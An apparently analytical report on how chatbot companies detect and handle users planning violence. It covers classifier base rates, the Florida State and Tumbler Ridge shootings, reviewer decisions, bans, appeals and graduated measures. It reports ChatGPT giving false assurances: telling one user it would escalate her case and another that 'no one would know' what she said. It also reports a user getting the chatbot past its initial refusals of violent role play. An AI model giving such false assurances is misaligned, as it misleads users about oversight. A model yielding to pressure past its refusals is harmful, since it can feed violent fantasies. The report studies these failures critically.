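The round numbers in this example are assumptions, not estimates of any real company's performance. A chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. Its classifier flags 90% of those 1,000 people and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then uphold 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | People planning violence | Everyone else |
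|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | about 1,000,000 |
| Kept after human review | 810 | about 10,000 |

The classifier in this example correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users, yet only about one in 1,100 of the people it flags is planning violence. Harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so even a 0.1% error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. Reviewers dismiss 99% of the false flags, but about 12 of every 13 people they keep on the list are still harmless. The two stages together also miss 190 of the 1,000 people planning violence, 100 at the classifier and 90 at review.

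The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

precision = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, the share of users who are planning violence, s is the sensitivity, and f is the false positive rate. For the classifier alone, p is 0.000001, s is 0.9 and f is 0.001, so precision is about 0.09%. When reviewers are included, the rates for the two stages are multiplied, so s becomes 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, f becomes 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001, and precision rises to about 7.5%.

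The next table changes only the classifier's false positive rate.

| Classifier's false positive rate | Harmless people flagged | Harmless people kept after review | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 100,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 100 | 89% |

Improving sensitivity raises precision much less. Catching all 1,000 people would add only 100 true flags, and the million false flags would remain. If a company wants to refer more of the right people without referring many more of the wrong ones, it mainly has to flag fewer harmless users.

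Nelson and colleagues did a similar calculation for their filter, with much higher base rates. One was a crisis in every 200 messages, 5,000 times the rate in the example above. At that rate, they projected that 38% of the filter's flags would be correct if it performed as it did on the simulated messages, and 3% if it performed as it did on the human-written ones. They concluded that a filter like theirs needs people to check its alerts.

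A company can also raise the cut-off so that its reviewers can keep up. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes how the team behind a mental health chatbot did this when screening for suicide and self-injury. At first, clinicians reviewed any conversation flagged by at least one of four automated checks. This produced more false positives than they could sustainably review, so the team began to require flags from three of the four. A higher cut-off reduces the workload but usually misses more real cases, and who gets noticed then depends partly on the size of the review team.

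The example leaves out review time. At five minutes each, a million flags would take about 83,000 hours. Some 40 full-time reviewers could do that in a year, but if the flags all arrived in one week, the company would need about 2,000 to review them that week. The example also treats each user as a single test, but a classifier may score every message. If the 0.1% error rate applied to each message and the errors were independent, a harmless user who sent 1,000 messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors cluster, though, so the classifier might flag some harmless users, such as horror writers, every week and others never.

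The least certain input is the figure of 1,000 users planning violence. Nobody knows the true number, and some of these users will never mention their plans to a chatbot. The FBI found no known leakage of intent for 44% of the active shooters it studied. If only half of the 1,000 wrote anything revealing, a classifier that caught 90% of those would find 450 people instead of 900 and would still raise a million false flags.

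The example probably makes human review look too effective as well. It gives reviewers the same 1% error rate for every false flag, but the conversations that mislead a classifier are often the ones that would mislead a person. On the other hand, some of the "false" flags would fall on people who aren't planning an attack but have broken a rule, or are frightening a former partner, and a reviewer might be glad to have seen those. (What false alarms cost the people concerned is a separate question, and the arithmetic doesn't settle it.)

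OpenAI's published figures suggest that its real system passes on far fewer people than the one in the example. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, whereas the reviewers in the example pass on nearly 11,000 people. OpenAI may have a much more accurate classifier, stricter reviewers or a higher bar for calling the police. A company can also make few referrals because it misses most of the real cases.

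### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused is Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student. The court records include more than 270 exhibits of ChatGPT conversations and AI-generated images, according to Campus Security Today's *OpenAI Sued Following Florida State University Shooting* (2026).

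WPTV, a Florida television station, reported that in the hours before the attack Ikner asked ChatGPT about suicide, and asked when the student union was busiest, how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention. According to PBS, state authorities say ChatGPT also gave him information about which gun and ammunition to use, and told him that an attack can get more coverage if children are involved.

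Many of these questions would be unremarkable on their own. Students want to know when the union is busy so that they can avoid the queue, and gun owners often ask about ammunition. The question about how many victims it takes is much more disturbing, though a journalism student could ask it. The sequence is alarming because one person asked all of this within hours, about a specific building. Hash-matching and blocklists would have been almost useless here, and a classifier that scored each message separately might have flagged one or two at most. A system that analyzed the messages together would have had a much better chance of detecting the threat. A system that picked up only the questions about suicide would have treated him as a danger to himself.

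That judgement benefits from hindsight, since the reported questions are the most incriminating from a large collection. Only OpenAI could find out how many other users asked ChatGPT a similar set of questions that month and hurt nobody.

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether its systems flagged Ikner's account before the shooting. A federal lawsuit filed on 11 May 2026 alleges that the company failed to recognise warning signs in his messages, The College Fix reported. If the software flagged nothing, detection failed. If it did flag something, a reviewer may have dismissed the conversation, or may not have reached it in time, since the most revealing messages came only hours before the shooting. Each failure would need a different remedy. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's systems did flag the account, so any failure came later in the process.

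OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters told Bloomberg, in a statement reproduced in Futurism's *The AI Murders*, that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". This is a reasonable reply to the charge that ChatGPT taught him something he couldn't have looked up, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI should have noticed him. Unlike a library that lends books about guns, OpenAI had a transcript of what he had said to ChatGPT that day.

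OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss a lawsuit over the FSU shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first claim is partly about detection. Whether OpenAI could have known depends on what its systems could detect in April 2025, a year before it announced safety summaries, and on what they recorded about the gunman's account.

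Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his office demanded the company's policies on users who threaten to harm others. In June a group of Members of Congress (2026) asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind when they notify the police about such users. The policies would show how OpenAI meant to handle flagged conversations. Investigators would also need the flags and review notes on Ikner's account to learn whether any of his conversations were flagged, and OpenAI has published neither.

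## Human review, escalation and who decides

When software flags a conversation, a staff member has to judge whether the user broke the rules and whether they might hurt someone. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the review of Jesse Van Rootselaar's account this way in a letter to Canada's AI minister, sent 16 days after the Tumbler Ridge attack.

Deciding whether to ban a user takes different skills from deciding whether to call the police. A reviewer can learn the usage policy and compare a message with it, but estimating whether a stranger will become violent is a job for threat assessors. In an August 2025 post, OpenAI described its reviewers as "a small team trained on our usage policies", a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*. That training prepares them well for the first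 decision, but less well for the second.

Reviewers also have less information than most people who hear a threat. A school counsellor can ask a student whether there is a gun at home, watch how the student reacts and phone the parents. OpenAI's description of its process doesn't mention reviewers questioning the user. Reviewers who are unsure can read further back in the user's history, but it may not contain the answer.

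One former reviewer felt she was reading people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Lee County woman also compared her chats with Claude to a diary. People write things in private that they would never say to anyone, so a reviewer needs to know how dark ordinary private writing can get. Reviewers can't easily learn this from flagged conversations, because software has already removed most of the ordinary ones. Some reviewers may start to see danger everywhere, and others may stop noticing it.

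The safety reviewers are also a much smaller group than the contractors who read chats to improve ChatGPT's answers. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, put the number of those contractors in the hundreds, while the Pulitzer Center called the team reading the most disturbing chats tiny. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a headcount for either group.

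Users can't find out from ChatGPT whether a person is reading their conversation. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of transcripts from Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded over nearly a month that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks tried to report this to OpenAI through the chat, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that his distress had automatically triggered a flag. Adler counts these among a series of false promises. He also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the tools could detect the problem even though the chatbot couldn't pass the case on.

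### Investigators, lawyers and outside experts

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team is among the specialists who handle serious cases. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that this team and the legal department both report to him, and that they set the standards for reporting cases to the police and apply them to individual users (quoted in Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). A dispute between investigators and lawyers would therefore presumably reach Kwon, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have said who makes the final decision.

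The team's early work on targets such as fraud and influence operations required finding links between accounts and people who hide their identities. By contrast, a teenager who describes violent fantasies under her own first name may be fairly easy to identify, but it is difficult to work out what she means.

O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria for referrals, and that mental health and behavioural experts "now" help to assess difficult cases. Her wording suggests that these experts were not part of the process in June 2025. She did not say whether they are employees or consultants, how much of a conversation they read, or what happens when they disagree with OpenAI's staff.

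Many American schools have threat assessment teams that include an administrator, a counsellor and a police officer. The officer can check whether police have been called to a student's home. OpenAI can hire a psychologist and a former detective, but neither can check this. To learn what the police know, the company usually has to identify the user to them, which is the step it is deciding whether to take.

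Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run Maiden Labs, a non-profit that studies AI risks, objects to leaving such decisions to companies at all. He told NPR that the only people looking at the safety systems are the people who make money from them. Better experts inside OpenAI wouldn't answer this objection, because the company would still choose them and decide whether to follow their advice. An outside regulator could hardly read every difficult case within hours. It could more realistically audit a sample afterwards, including cases the company decided not to report.

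Anthropic calls its equivalent group the Safeguards team. The company's August 2025 post on safeguards listed specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, but no threat assessors or clinicians. It is unclear whether Anthropic's reviewers in the Lee County case could contact the police on their own authority or needed a manager's approval. Even less is public about Google's reviewers.

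### The June 2025 decision

The basic facts of the Tumbler Ridge case come from OpenAI. In June 2025, its automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account and human reviewers examined it. The company banned the account for violating its usage policy but did not contact the police. O'Leary explained that, based on what OpenAI could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Sam Altman later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

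The Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's internal debate in February 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some thought they pointed to possible real-world violence and urged senior management to contact Canadian police, but management decided against it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the activity had not met the company's threshold of "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

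If the Journal's account is right, a dozen people at OpenAI took this case seriously enough to argue about it, so overwork among reviewers doesn't explain the decision. The account also fits poorly with the August 2025 post, which gave the impression that reviewers themselves decide whether a threat is imminent. In June, the employees who wanted a referral apparently had to persuade someone above them.

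In giving their reasons, the spokeswoman spoke of an imminent risk and O'Leary spoke of imminent planning. Someone with a gun and a violent temper can be an imminent risk without having planned anything, so reviewers who looked for a plan would miss some dangerous people. OpenAI hasn't published the wording its staff used in June 2025. It has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today.

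The people suing OpenAI allege more than the Journal reported. According to one of the lawsuits filed in April 2026, the automated flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase may only be the name of a category, and software can put a violent short story in such a category by mistake. The plaintiffs also allege that the Intelligence and Investigations team read the conversations, found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

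In 30 further complaints filed on 2 September 2026, plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's global affairs team had overruled this recommendation. The team handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when their clients believe something but have no first-hand knowledge of it. Lehane is not a defendant.

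Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. He also denied that political or public relations concerns play a part in such decisions. He did not say in his statement to NPR who made the decision.

According to both the Journal and the complaints, some staff wanted to call the police. The claim about Lehane appears only in the complaints, and OpenAI firmly denies it. The company's emails and review notes could settle the matter if the lawsuits get far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them. If executives rejected a referral to avoid bad publicity, OpenAI would need to keep them out of such decisions. But changing who decides would achieve little if managers sincerely applied the company's standard and concluded that the account did not meet it. OpenAI would then have to change the standard.

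In May 2026 the Journal reported that the disagreement within OpenAI went beyond this account. Some employees wanted the company to refer more users, while its lawyers stressed privacy. OpenAI had reported a student in Tennessee to the police, but not a teenager in Texas. These two outcomes aren't enough to establish whether OpenAI was consistent. An auditor would have to compare many similar conversations and the reasons reviewers recorded for each decision.

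Both groups of employees have reasonable concerns, and their jobs probably influence what they worry about. An investigator who has read a frightening conversation knows that the user may act. Kwon said his staff know they may face "a decision that they'll think about for the rest of their lives". A mistaken referral is less likely to trouble them, because they may never learn that police frightened a harmless person. Lawyers have more reason to think about that person and the company's promises to everyone else.

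### What the unsealed chats add

In December 2026, the public learned much more about what Van Rootselaar had written. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried to keep the logs sealed, citing Canadian privacy law, the continuing police investigation and an American law on electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December that the company had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy. Neither the RCMP nor the government of British Columbia had asked for the logs to be sealed. She ordered the release of most of the material on 8 December, but allowed conversations about making weapons and explosives to stay sealed.

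Several of the most revealing messages date from before the ban. *Mass Murderer’s Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Van Rootselaar telling ChatGPT in December 2024 that she wanted to "go on like, a historical shooting". *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) quotes her writing in spring 2025, "Honestly I think about doing harm or like, a mass casualty attack". ChatGPT replied that dark thoughts without intent to act were more common than people realised. She answered that she was not ashamed or scared of the thoughts and that she enjoyed them. She added, "I sometimes think about actually doing bad things, I just haven't".

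Van Rootselaar wrote other messages after the June decision, so they can't have influenced it. *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) describes filings that include exchanges from the day of the attack. She had opened a second account after the ban, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

The table sorts the main items by whether reviewers could have seen them in June 2025.

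| When | What the filings or news reports describe | Available in June 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | She says she wants to carry out a "historical" shooting | Yes |
| Spring 2025 | She says she thinks about a mass-casualty attack and enjoys the thought | Yes |
| May 2025 | She and ChatGPT role-play an attack in a shopping mall | Yes |
| June 2025 | She describes gun violence over several days | Yes, and OpenAI reviewed the account that month |
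| About August 2025 | She asks whether people would idolise her after a mass shooting | No |
| "Several months" before the attack | She says she owns semi-automatic rifles | Probably not |
| 10 February 2026 | She uses ChatGPT on the day of the attack | No |
| No date in the news reports | She says she has access to firearms and enjoys playing with explosives | Unclear |
| No date in the news reports | She says she is going to carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall | Unclear |

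"Available" here means only that the message existed. OpenAI says its reviewers consider patterns of behaviour over time, but it hasn't said how far back they read in this case. According to Harrison Dupré, Van Rootselaar's exchanges with ChatGPT eventually numbered many thousands. If 5,000 had existed by June and a reviewer had spent ten seconds on each, reading them all would have taken almost 14 hours. A reviewer who looked only at the days around the flag could have missed both the December statement and the spring one.

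Much of the material took the form of fiction or role play. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026) describes stories in which Van Rootselaar herself shoots people, including a child and the police officers who respond to an attack on a mall. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports that, according to the filings, she had played out a school attack dozens of times. ChatGPT often refused at first, but she found ways around its refusals.

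The stories are weaker evidence than her direct statements, since many people write violent fiction and some put themselves in it. But in the spring conversation, she described the fantasies as her own thoughts and corrected ChatGPT when it offered her an innocent explanation. A reviewer who had read that exchange would have had good reason to take the role play more seriously.

ChatGPT's own replies are less useful as evidence. In the undated conversation about firearms and explosives, it allegedly told her, "You've bridged fantasy and reality." A chatbot playing along with a dark conversation may produce such a line for dramatic effect, even if it reads like the conclusion of a threat assessment, so a reviewer would have to look at what she had written to prompt it. During the exchange about West Edmonton Mall, ChatGPT told her that it was not turning her in and that "no one would know"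 what she told it. Like the promises to Brooks, this assurance was unreliable, because OpenAI's staff could read her messages and did review her account.

OpenAI's lawyers say the published excerpts give a distorted picture. In a motion to dismiss the lawsuits, they accept that the messages involved violent content but say none of them refers to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School or any of the plaintiffs. They also accuse the plaintiffs of leaving out messages that undermine their case. They say that in the complete version of one quoted conversation, ChatGPT refused to engage and implored the user "to get help immediately".

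Without the school's name, it is harder to argue that OpenAI could have foreseen this particular attack. The name matters less to whether she needed police attention, because officers could have visited her at home without knowing which building she might attack, if OpenAI's records were good enough to identify her.

OpenAI also points out that ChatGPT encouraged her to seek help more than 500 times. That count covers all her use, including the months after the ban, and it fairly answers the charge that the chatbot only egged her on. But it also means that the model's replies repeatedly marked these conversations as troubling. OpenAI could easily have monitored for a long run of such replies to one account, though this would also have flagged many unhappy users who threaten nobody.

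### What a careful reviewer could have concluded

The June decision can be judged fairly only on what OpenAI knew at the time. Police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily taken away the family's guns. Van Rootselaar had allegedly used the gaming platform Roblox to simulate a mass shooting in a mall. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's reviewers knew any of this. They also could not have known about the messages she would later send from her second account.

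For at least six months, the user had talked about committing a mass shooting. She took pleasure in the idea and had said so outside any fictional story, and she then spent several days describing gun violence. In threat assessment terms, this looks like fixation. The messages known to predate the ban don't include a chosen target, a date or any practical preparation, and she had written that she hadn't acted on her thoughts.

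A reviewer who applied a test of credible and imminent harm could reasonably have decided that this account didn't meet it. The attack came about eight months later, which is not imminent in the ordinary sense. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and the reviewers had probably seen others write horrifying things and never act on them. On the evidence that can be dated, their decision looks defensible under a test that was badly suited to the case. Planning an attack can take months, and reviewers who apply a test of imminence have to wait for signs that may appear only at the end, or never appear in the chat.

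But a careful reviewer should still have been uncomfortable with a ban alone. The ban removed the company's best way of seeing what she was thinking, and it left nobody responsible for finding out whether she had a gun. Reviewers could have known at the time that police might have information OpenAI lacked. Police did, and a referral would have let officers compare her messages with what they already knew about the household. It might not have prevented the attack, because the officers had already dealt with the family and its guns and might have visited again, found no grounds to act and left.

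Some employees wanted to call the police, so the case for a referral isn't purely a product of hindsight. But being right about this account is only weak evidence that their judgement was good in general. Suppose they had urged OpenAI to refer 100 users that year, and only Van Rootselaar went on to attack anyone. News reports about Tumbler Ridge would not need to mention the other 99, so the employees would look just as prescient as if they had recommended only one referral all year. Assessing their judgement would require knowing how often staff recommended a referral and what happened to those users.

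O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today has a similar weakness, because she made it when everyone knew what the user had done. A better test would mix the account's record as it stood in June 2025 with dozens of similar ones from the same month and show them to threat assessors who didn't recognise the case. If most assessors picked out her account as one the police should check, OpenAI's decision was poor even by the standards of the time. If they couldn't distinguish it from the others, OpenAI would have had to refer many of those users too to be sure of including her. OpenAI has the records to run this test but doesn't appear to have published one.

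The judgement could also change once the undated conversations have dates. A user who says she is going to carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall has stated an intention and a target. If she also says she has access to firearms, she has stated the means. If OpenAI's staff had those messages in June 2025, the decision not to call the police would be very hard to defend. If she wrote them from the second account, the reviewers could not have seen them in June, and the more serious failure was that OpenAI didn't notice a banned user had come back.

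## Account bans, appeals and milder measures

OpenAI aims to ban an account as soon as it finds an offence that warrants it, and the ban gives the company a record that the user broke a rule. It also cuts off any help the user was getting with a plan and ends any role-play of massacres with ChatGPT. The user learns that the company has noticed the offence, and OpenAI says a ban makes clear that they "have crossed a line".

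Reviewers can ban a user based on messages alone, without forming any view of the person who wrote them. A horror writer who ignored several warnings may get the same penalty as a man who is planning to shoot his boss. Nobody asks the man whether he owns a gun or warns his boss. He can also try to open a new account, as Van Rootselaar did.

### The second account

OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who came back, including people it had banned over violence. According to O'Leary, the system missed Van Rootselaar's second account, and OpenAI found it only after her name became public. The company then gave the account to the police, who were investigating eight deaths.

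To recognise a returning user, a company has to match details such as an email address, phone number, payment card, device or internet address. A determined person can change most of these quickly. Loose matching can flag the wrong people, because siblings may share a laptop and a whole school may share one internet address. OpenAI hasn't said which details it compares. It found the second account after her name came out, which suggests that the account contained something that pointed to her, although the police may have supplied an email address or phone number. If both accounts carried her real name, a search for the names of users banned over violence could have found the second one months earlier.

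O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would get better at detecting attempts to evade its safeguards, prioritize finding the highest-risk offenders, and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence. The promise about high-risk offenders is probably the most useful, because no company can search equally hard for every user it has banned. But to keep that promise, OpenAI has to rank banned users by how dangerous they seem, which requires knowing more than that they broke a rule.

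The letter set no deadline and no measure of success. OpenAI could publish how many users banned over violence come back and how long it takes to find them. It could also pay testers to get banned and try to return, then publish the results. Neither set of figures appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a user banned today would find it harder to come back than Van Rootselaar did.

### Whether a ban leaves everyone less informed

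Until June 2025, OpenAI could read what Van Rootselaar typed into an account it knew was worrying. It then closed the account, so it could no longer see what she would write next, and didn't tell the police until after the attack. On this argument, a ban without a referral can be worse than doing nothing, because an open account would at least have continued to provide evidence. The argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

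One drawback of a ban is that the company can lose sight of what the user writes next, although the ban doesn't erase earlier messages. In this case she kept writing to ChatGPT from the second account, so OpenAI still received her messages but lost the connection between the two accounts. When she asked in about August whether people would idolise her after a mass shooting, a reviewer looking only at the second account would have seen one very disturbing question. The old account could have shown that the question followed months of talk about committing such a shooting. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether its software flagged anything on the second account.

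The argument also assumes that OpenAI would have kept watching the user, which is doubtful unless "watching" means an occasional look. In the process OpenAI describes, reviewers look at an account when software flags it. OpenAI doesn't mention a list of worrying users for staff to check every week, and the Pulitzer Center describes a team that cannot keep up, so such a list seems unlikely. But if the account had stayed open, each new flag would have brought a reviewer back to the same history, and a user who acted out school attacks dozens of times would probably have set off more flags.

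Somebody would then have had to act on what they saw. Several months before the attack, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she owned semi-automatic rifles. A reviewer who read this alongside her earlier messages would have seen both a long fixation and the means to act on it, and would have had a much stronger case for calling the police than in June. Managers who wanted evidence of imminent planning might still have decided against calling.

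Finally, the user has to keep writing candidly. Van Rootselaar did so even after a ban had shown her that OpenAI was paying attention. A ban might lead other people to go quiet, switch to another company's chatbot or run an open-weight model at home. Nobody knows how many banned users move elsewhere, and the companies that ban them can't easily find out.

Even if every premise held, leaving the account open would have had serious drawbacks. ChatGPT would have kept discussing killing with someone OpenAI considered dangerous enough to observe. If she had then attacked, the company would have had to explain to the families why it kept serving her. It would also have been carrying out a kind of covert surveillance without court approval or a police officer to act on the results. The argument therefore supports adding to the ban better than it supports leaving the account open. Possible additions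 include a police referral or, where the evidence falls short of one, a serious effort to notice if the user returns.

### How appeals work

A banned user can appeal to OpenAI by email or through its support service. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company may tell users why it acted and may consider new information they provide. In a report to the European Union covering 2024, OpenAI said that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations. OpenAI aims to finish reviewing appeals from users in the United Kingdom within ten business days, though complex cases may take longer.

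Anthropic's users can appeal a ban by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. They can also delete the account or export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic warns on its support page that replies are taking longer than normal.

An appeal may be the user's first chance to explain. Reviewers initially see only the conversation, but on appeal a novelist can send them the manuscript. This helps honest users, but a dishonest one can use any chatbot to produce a few chapters of a thriller in minutes. Mistakes are also more serious in appeals against violence bans than in spam appeals. A novelist who is wrongly rejected loses a writing tool, but a reviewer who believes the wrong person may give a future attacker his account back.

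Some people with a good case probably never appeal. A user who wrote, during a bad week, about killing a relative may be too ashamed to appeal, or may fear that whoever reviews the appeal will call the police.

### How many bans companies reverse

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with those from earlier editions and from Anthropic (2025). The last column is calculated from the others.

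| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake in 2026, become more generous on appeal, or banned accounts for a different mix of reasons. It bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and signing up from a country it doesn't serve. It doesn't break the totals down by reason, so violence could account for a few hundred of the 11.4 million bans or for many thousands.

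The 11% is not Anthropic's error rate either, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed and the other bans may include mistakes that nobody challenged. The 42,000 reversals are roughly the number of mistakes Anthropic has acknowledged. If the unchallenged bans were wrong as often as the challenged ones, there would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans in total. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than people running large numbers of fake accounts.

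Other online services reverse a larger share of the decisions that users challenge. The European Commission found that platforms in the EU had reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. Most of the difference may arise because the European figure includes decisions about single posts, which moderators can easily restore if they removed them by mistake.

OpenAI publishes much less. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the company to release spreadsheets about its EU users, but these are a poor guide to the number of bans. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension totals include many people who never lost access. One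 piece of content can also appear several times if OpenAI took several actions over it.

This may not improve soon. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but as Rijo points out, it has not committed to including the number of account bans or automatically ended chats.

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which OpenAI or Anthropic reversed a ban over violent content on appeal. Such reversals may well happen without becoming public, because the companies don't discuss individual users, and users who publicised a successful appeal would have to reveal the messages that got them banned. But without any cases or a breakdown by reason, nobody outside the companies can judge whether appeals work for people such as novelists banned over violent fiction. Either company could fix this by publishing separate totals for violence, with a few anonymised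 examples of successful and failed appeals.

### Steps short of a ban

In 2024 OpenAI had an automated system that tracked each account's violations and warned users that their accounts might be terminated. Users who repeatedly broke the rules could lose access to a particular service or their whole account. This approach makes sense for people who test the rules or don't know them. It is less suited to people fixated on violence, because they can dwell on killing for weeks without asking for anything the rules forbid. During 2026 OpenAI introduced or announced several measures that it can use earlier, or that bring in someone other than the police.

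| Measure | Date | When it applies | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted contact | Launched 7 May 2026 | An adult who has named a contact shows a serious risk of self-harm | The contact and the user |
| Notice of a teenager's ban | July 2026 | OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence | Parents with a linked account |
| Stricter answers | Announced 30 October 2026 | Recent chats show warning signs of violence | Nobody else |
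| Ended chat | Announced 30 October 2026 | The user seems fixated on violence | The user |
| Temporary pause | Announced 30 October 2026 | ChatGPT has ended several chats for that reason | The user, with notices to parents planned |
| In-chat warning | Announced 9 December 2026 | The risk of violence seems to be rising | The user |

Stricter answers are the mildest of these measures. After warning signs in recent chats, ChatGPT becomes more cautious with information that someone could misuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't define the warning signs and was still working on how to recognise them reliably. If software wrongly flagged a million people, sending police to their homes would be a disaster, but giving them vaguer answers about shotguns for a while would be a nuisance. OpenAI can therefore use this measure even when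 it has only a slight suspicion about someone.

Some of the October limits apply to all users, including those who have raised no suspicion. ChatGPT is to give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them, and to avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks did. Such a rule might have affected the answer when the accused Florida State University gunman reportedly asked how many victims it takes to attract media attention. It will also frustrate historians and criminologists, because it applies whatever the user's reason for asking. Users can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*.

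ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they have shown no violent intent. OpenAI estimates who is under 18 from how people use ChatGPT, so some adults will get the teenage version. OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happens. Those adults can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company.

### Ended chats and pauses

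Ending a chat leaves the user's account open. The user can presumably start another chat, since OpenAI plans to pause an account only after ending several. This avoids part of the problem with a ban, because later messages stay attached to the same account and its history. Ending a chat may also stop a long role play from building on earlier messages. ChatGPT often refused Van Rootselaar's violent requests at first and then complied, and ending the chat would have given her less chance to argue than a refusal did.

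But ending a chat also stops any help the chatbot was giving. ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help didn't stop Van Rootselaar, but similar persistence might persuade another user, and an automatic cutoff could end the chat before it does.

Anthropic made a different choice in August 2025, when it let some Claude models end abusive conversations but instructed them not to do so if a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. After Claude ended a conversation, the user could immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic was mainly concerned with the possible welfare of the model, so the two companies were trying to solve different problems, but they still disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking to someone who may be dangerous. Neither has published evidence that its approach makes violence less likely.

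A temporary pause is closer to a ban. It gives an angry person time to calm down, which could help after a dismissal or a break-up, but OpenAI sees nothing from the account during the pause, and the user may go elsewhere. OpenAI says it has zero tolerance for using its tools to assist in committing violence, so a user who asks for help with an attack should be banned, while one who keeps returning to violent thoughts may only be paused. Van Rootselaar's messages in the spring of 2025 would have been hard to assign to either category. She described enjoying the thought of a mass-casualty attack, but the published excerpt contains no request for help in carrying one out.

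On 9 December 2026 OpenAI announced in-chat warnings and temporary account pauses as part of a partnership with Moonshot, an organisation that works against violent extremism online (not the Chinese AI company of the same name). Moonshot is known for the Redirect Method, developed with Google's Jigsaw unit, which used adverts to direct people searching for extremist material to videos arguing against it. An in-chat warning similarly reaches someone while they are looking for violent content.

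OpenAI had said on 30 October that its new safeguards would begin rolling out within weeks, so it had less than six weeks of experience with them by the time of the announcement. That may be enough for early results on whether people change the subject after a warning, but it is far too short to show whether fewer of them attack anyone, because attacks are rare and can take months to prepare. A fall in violent messages could also mean that users had learnt to phrase them differently or had moved to another chatbot.

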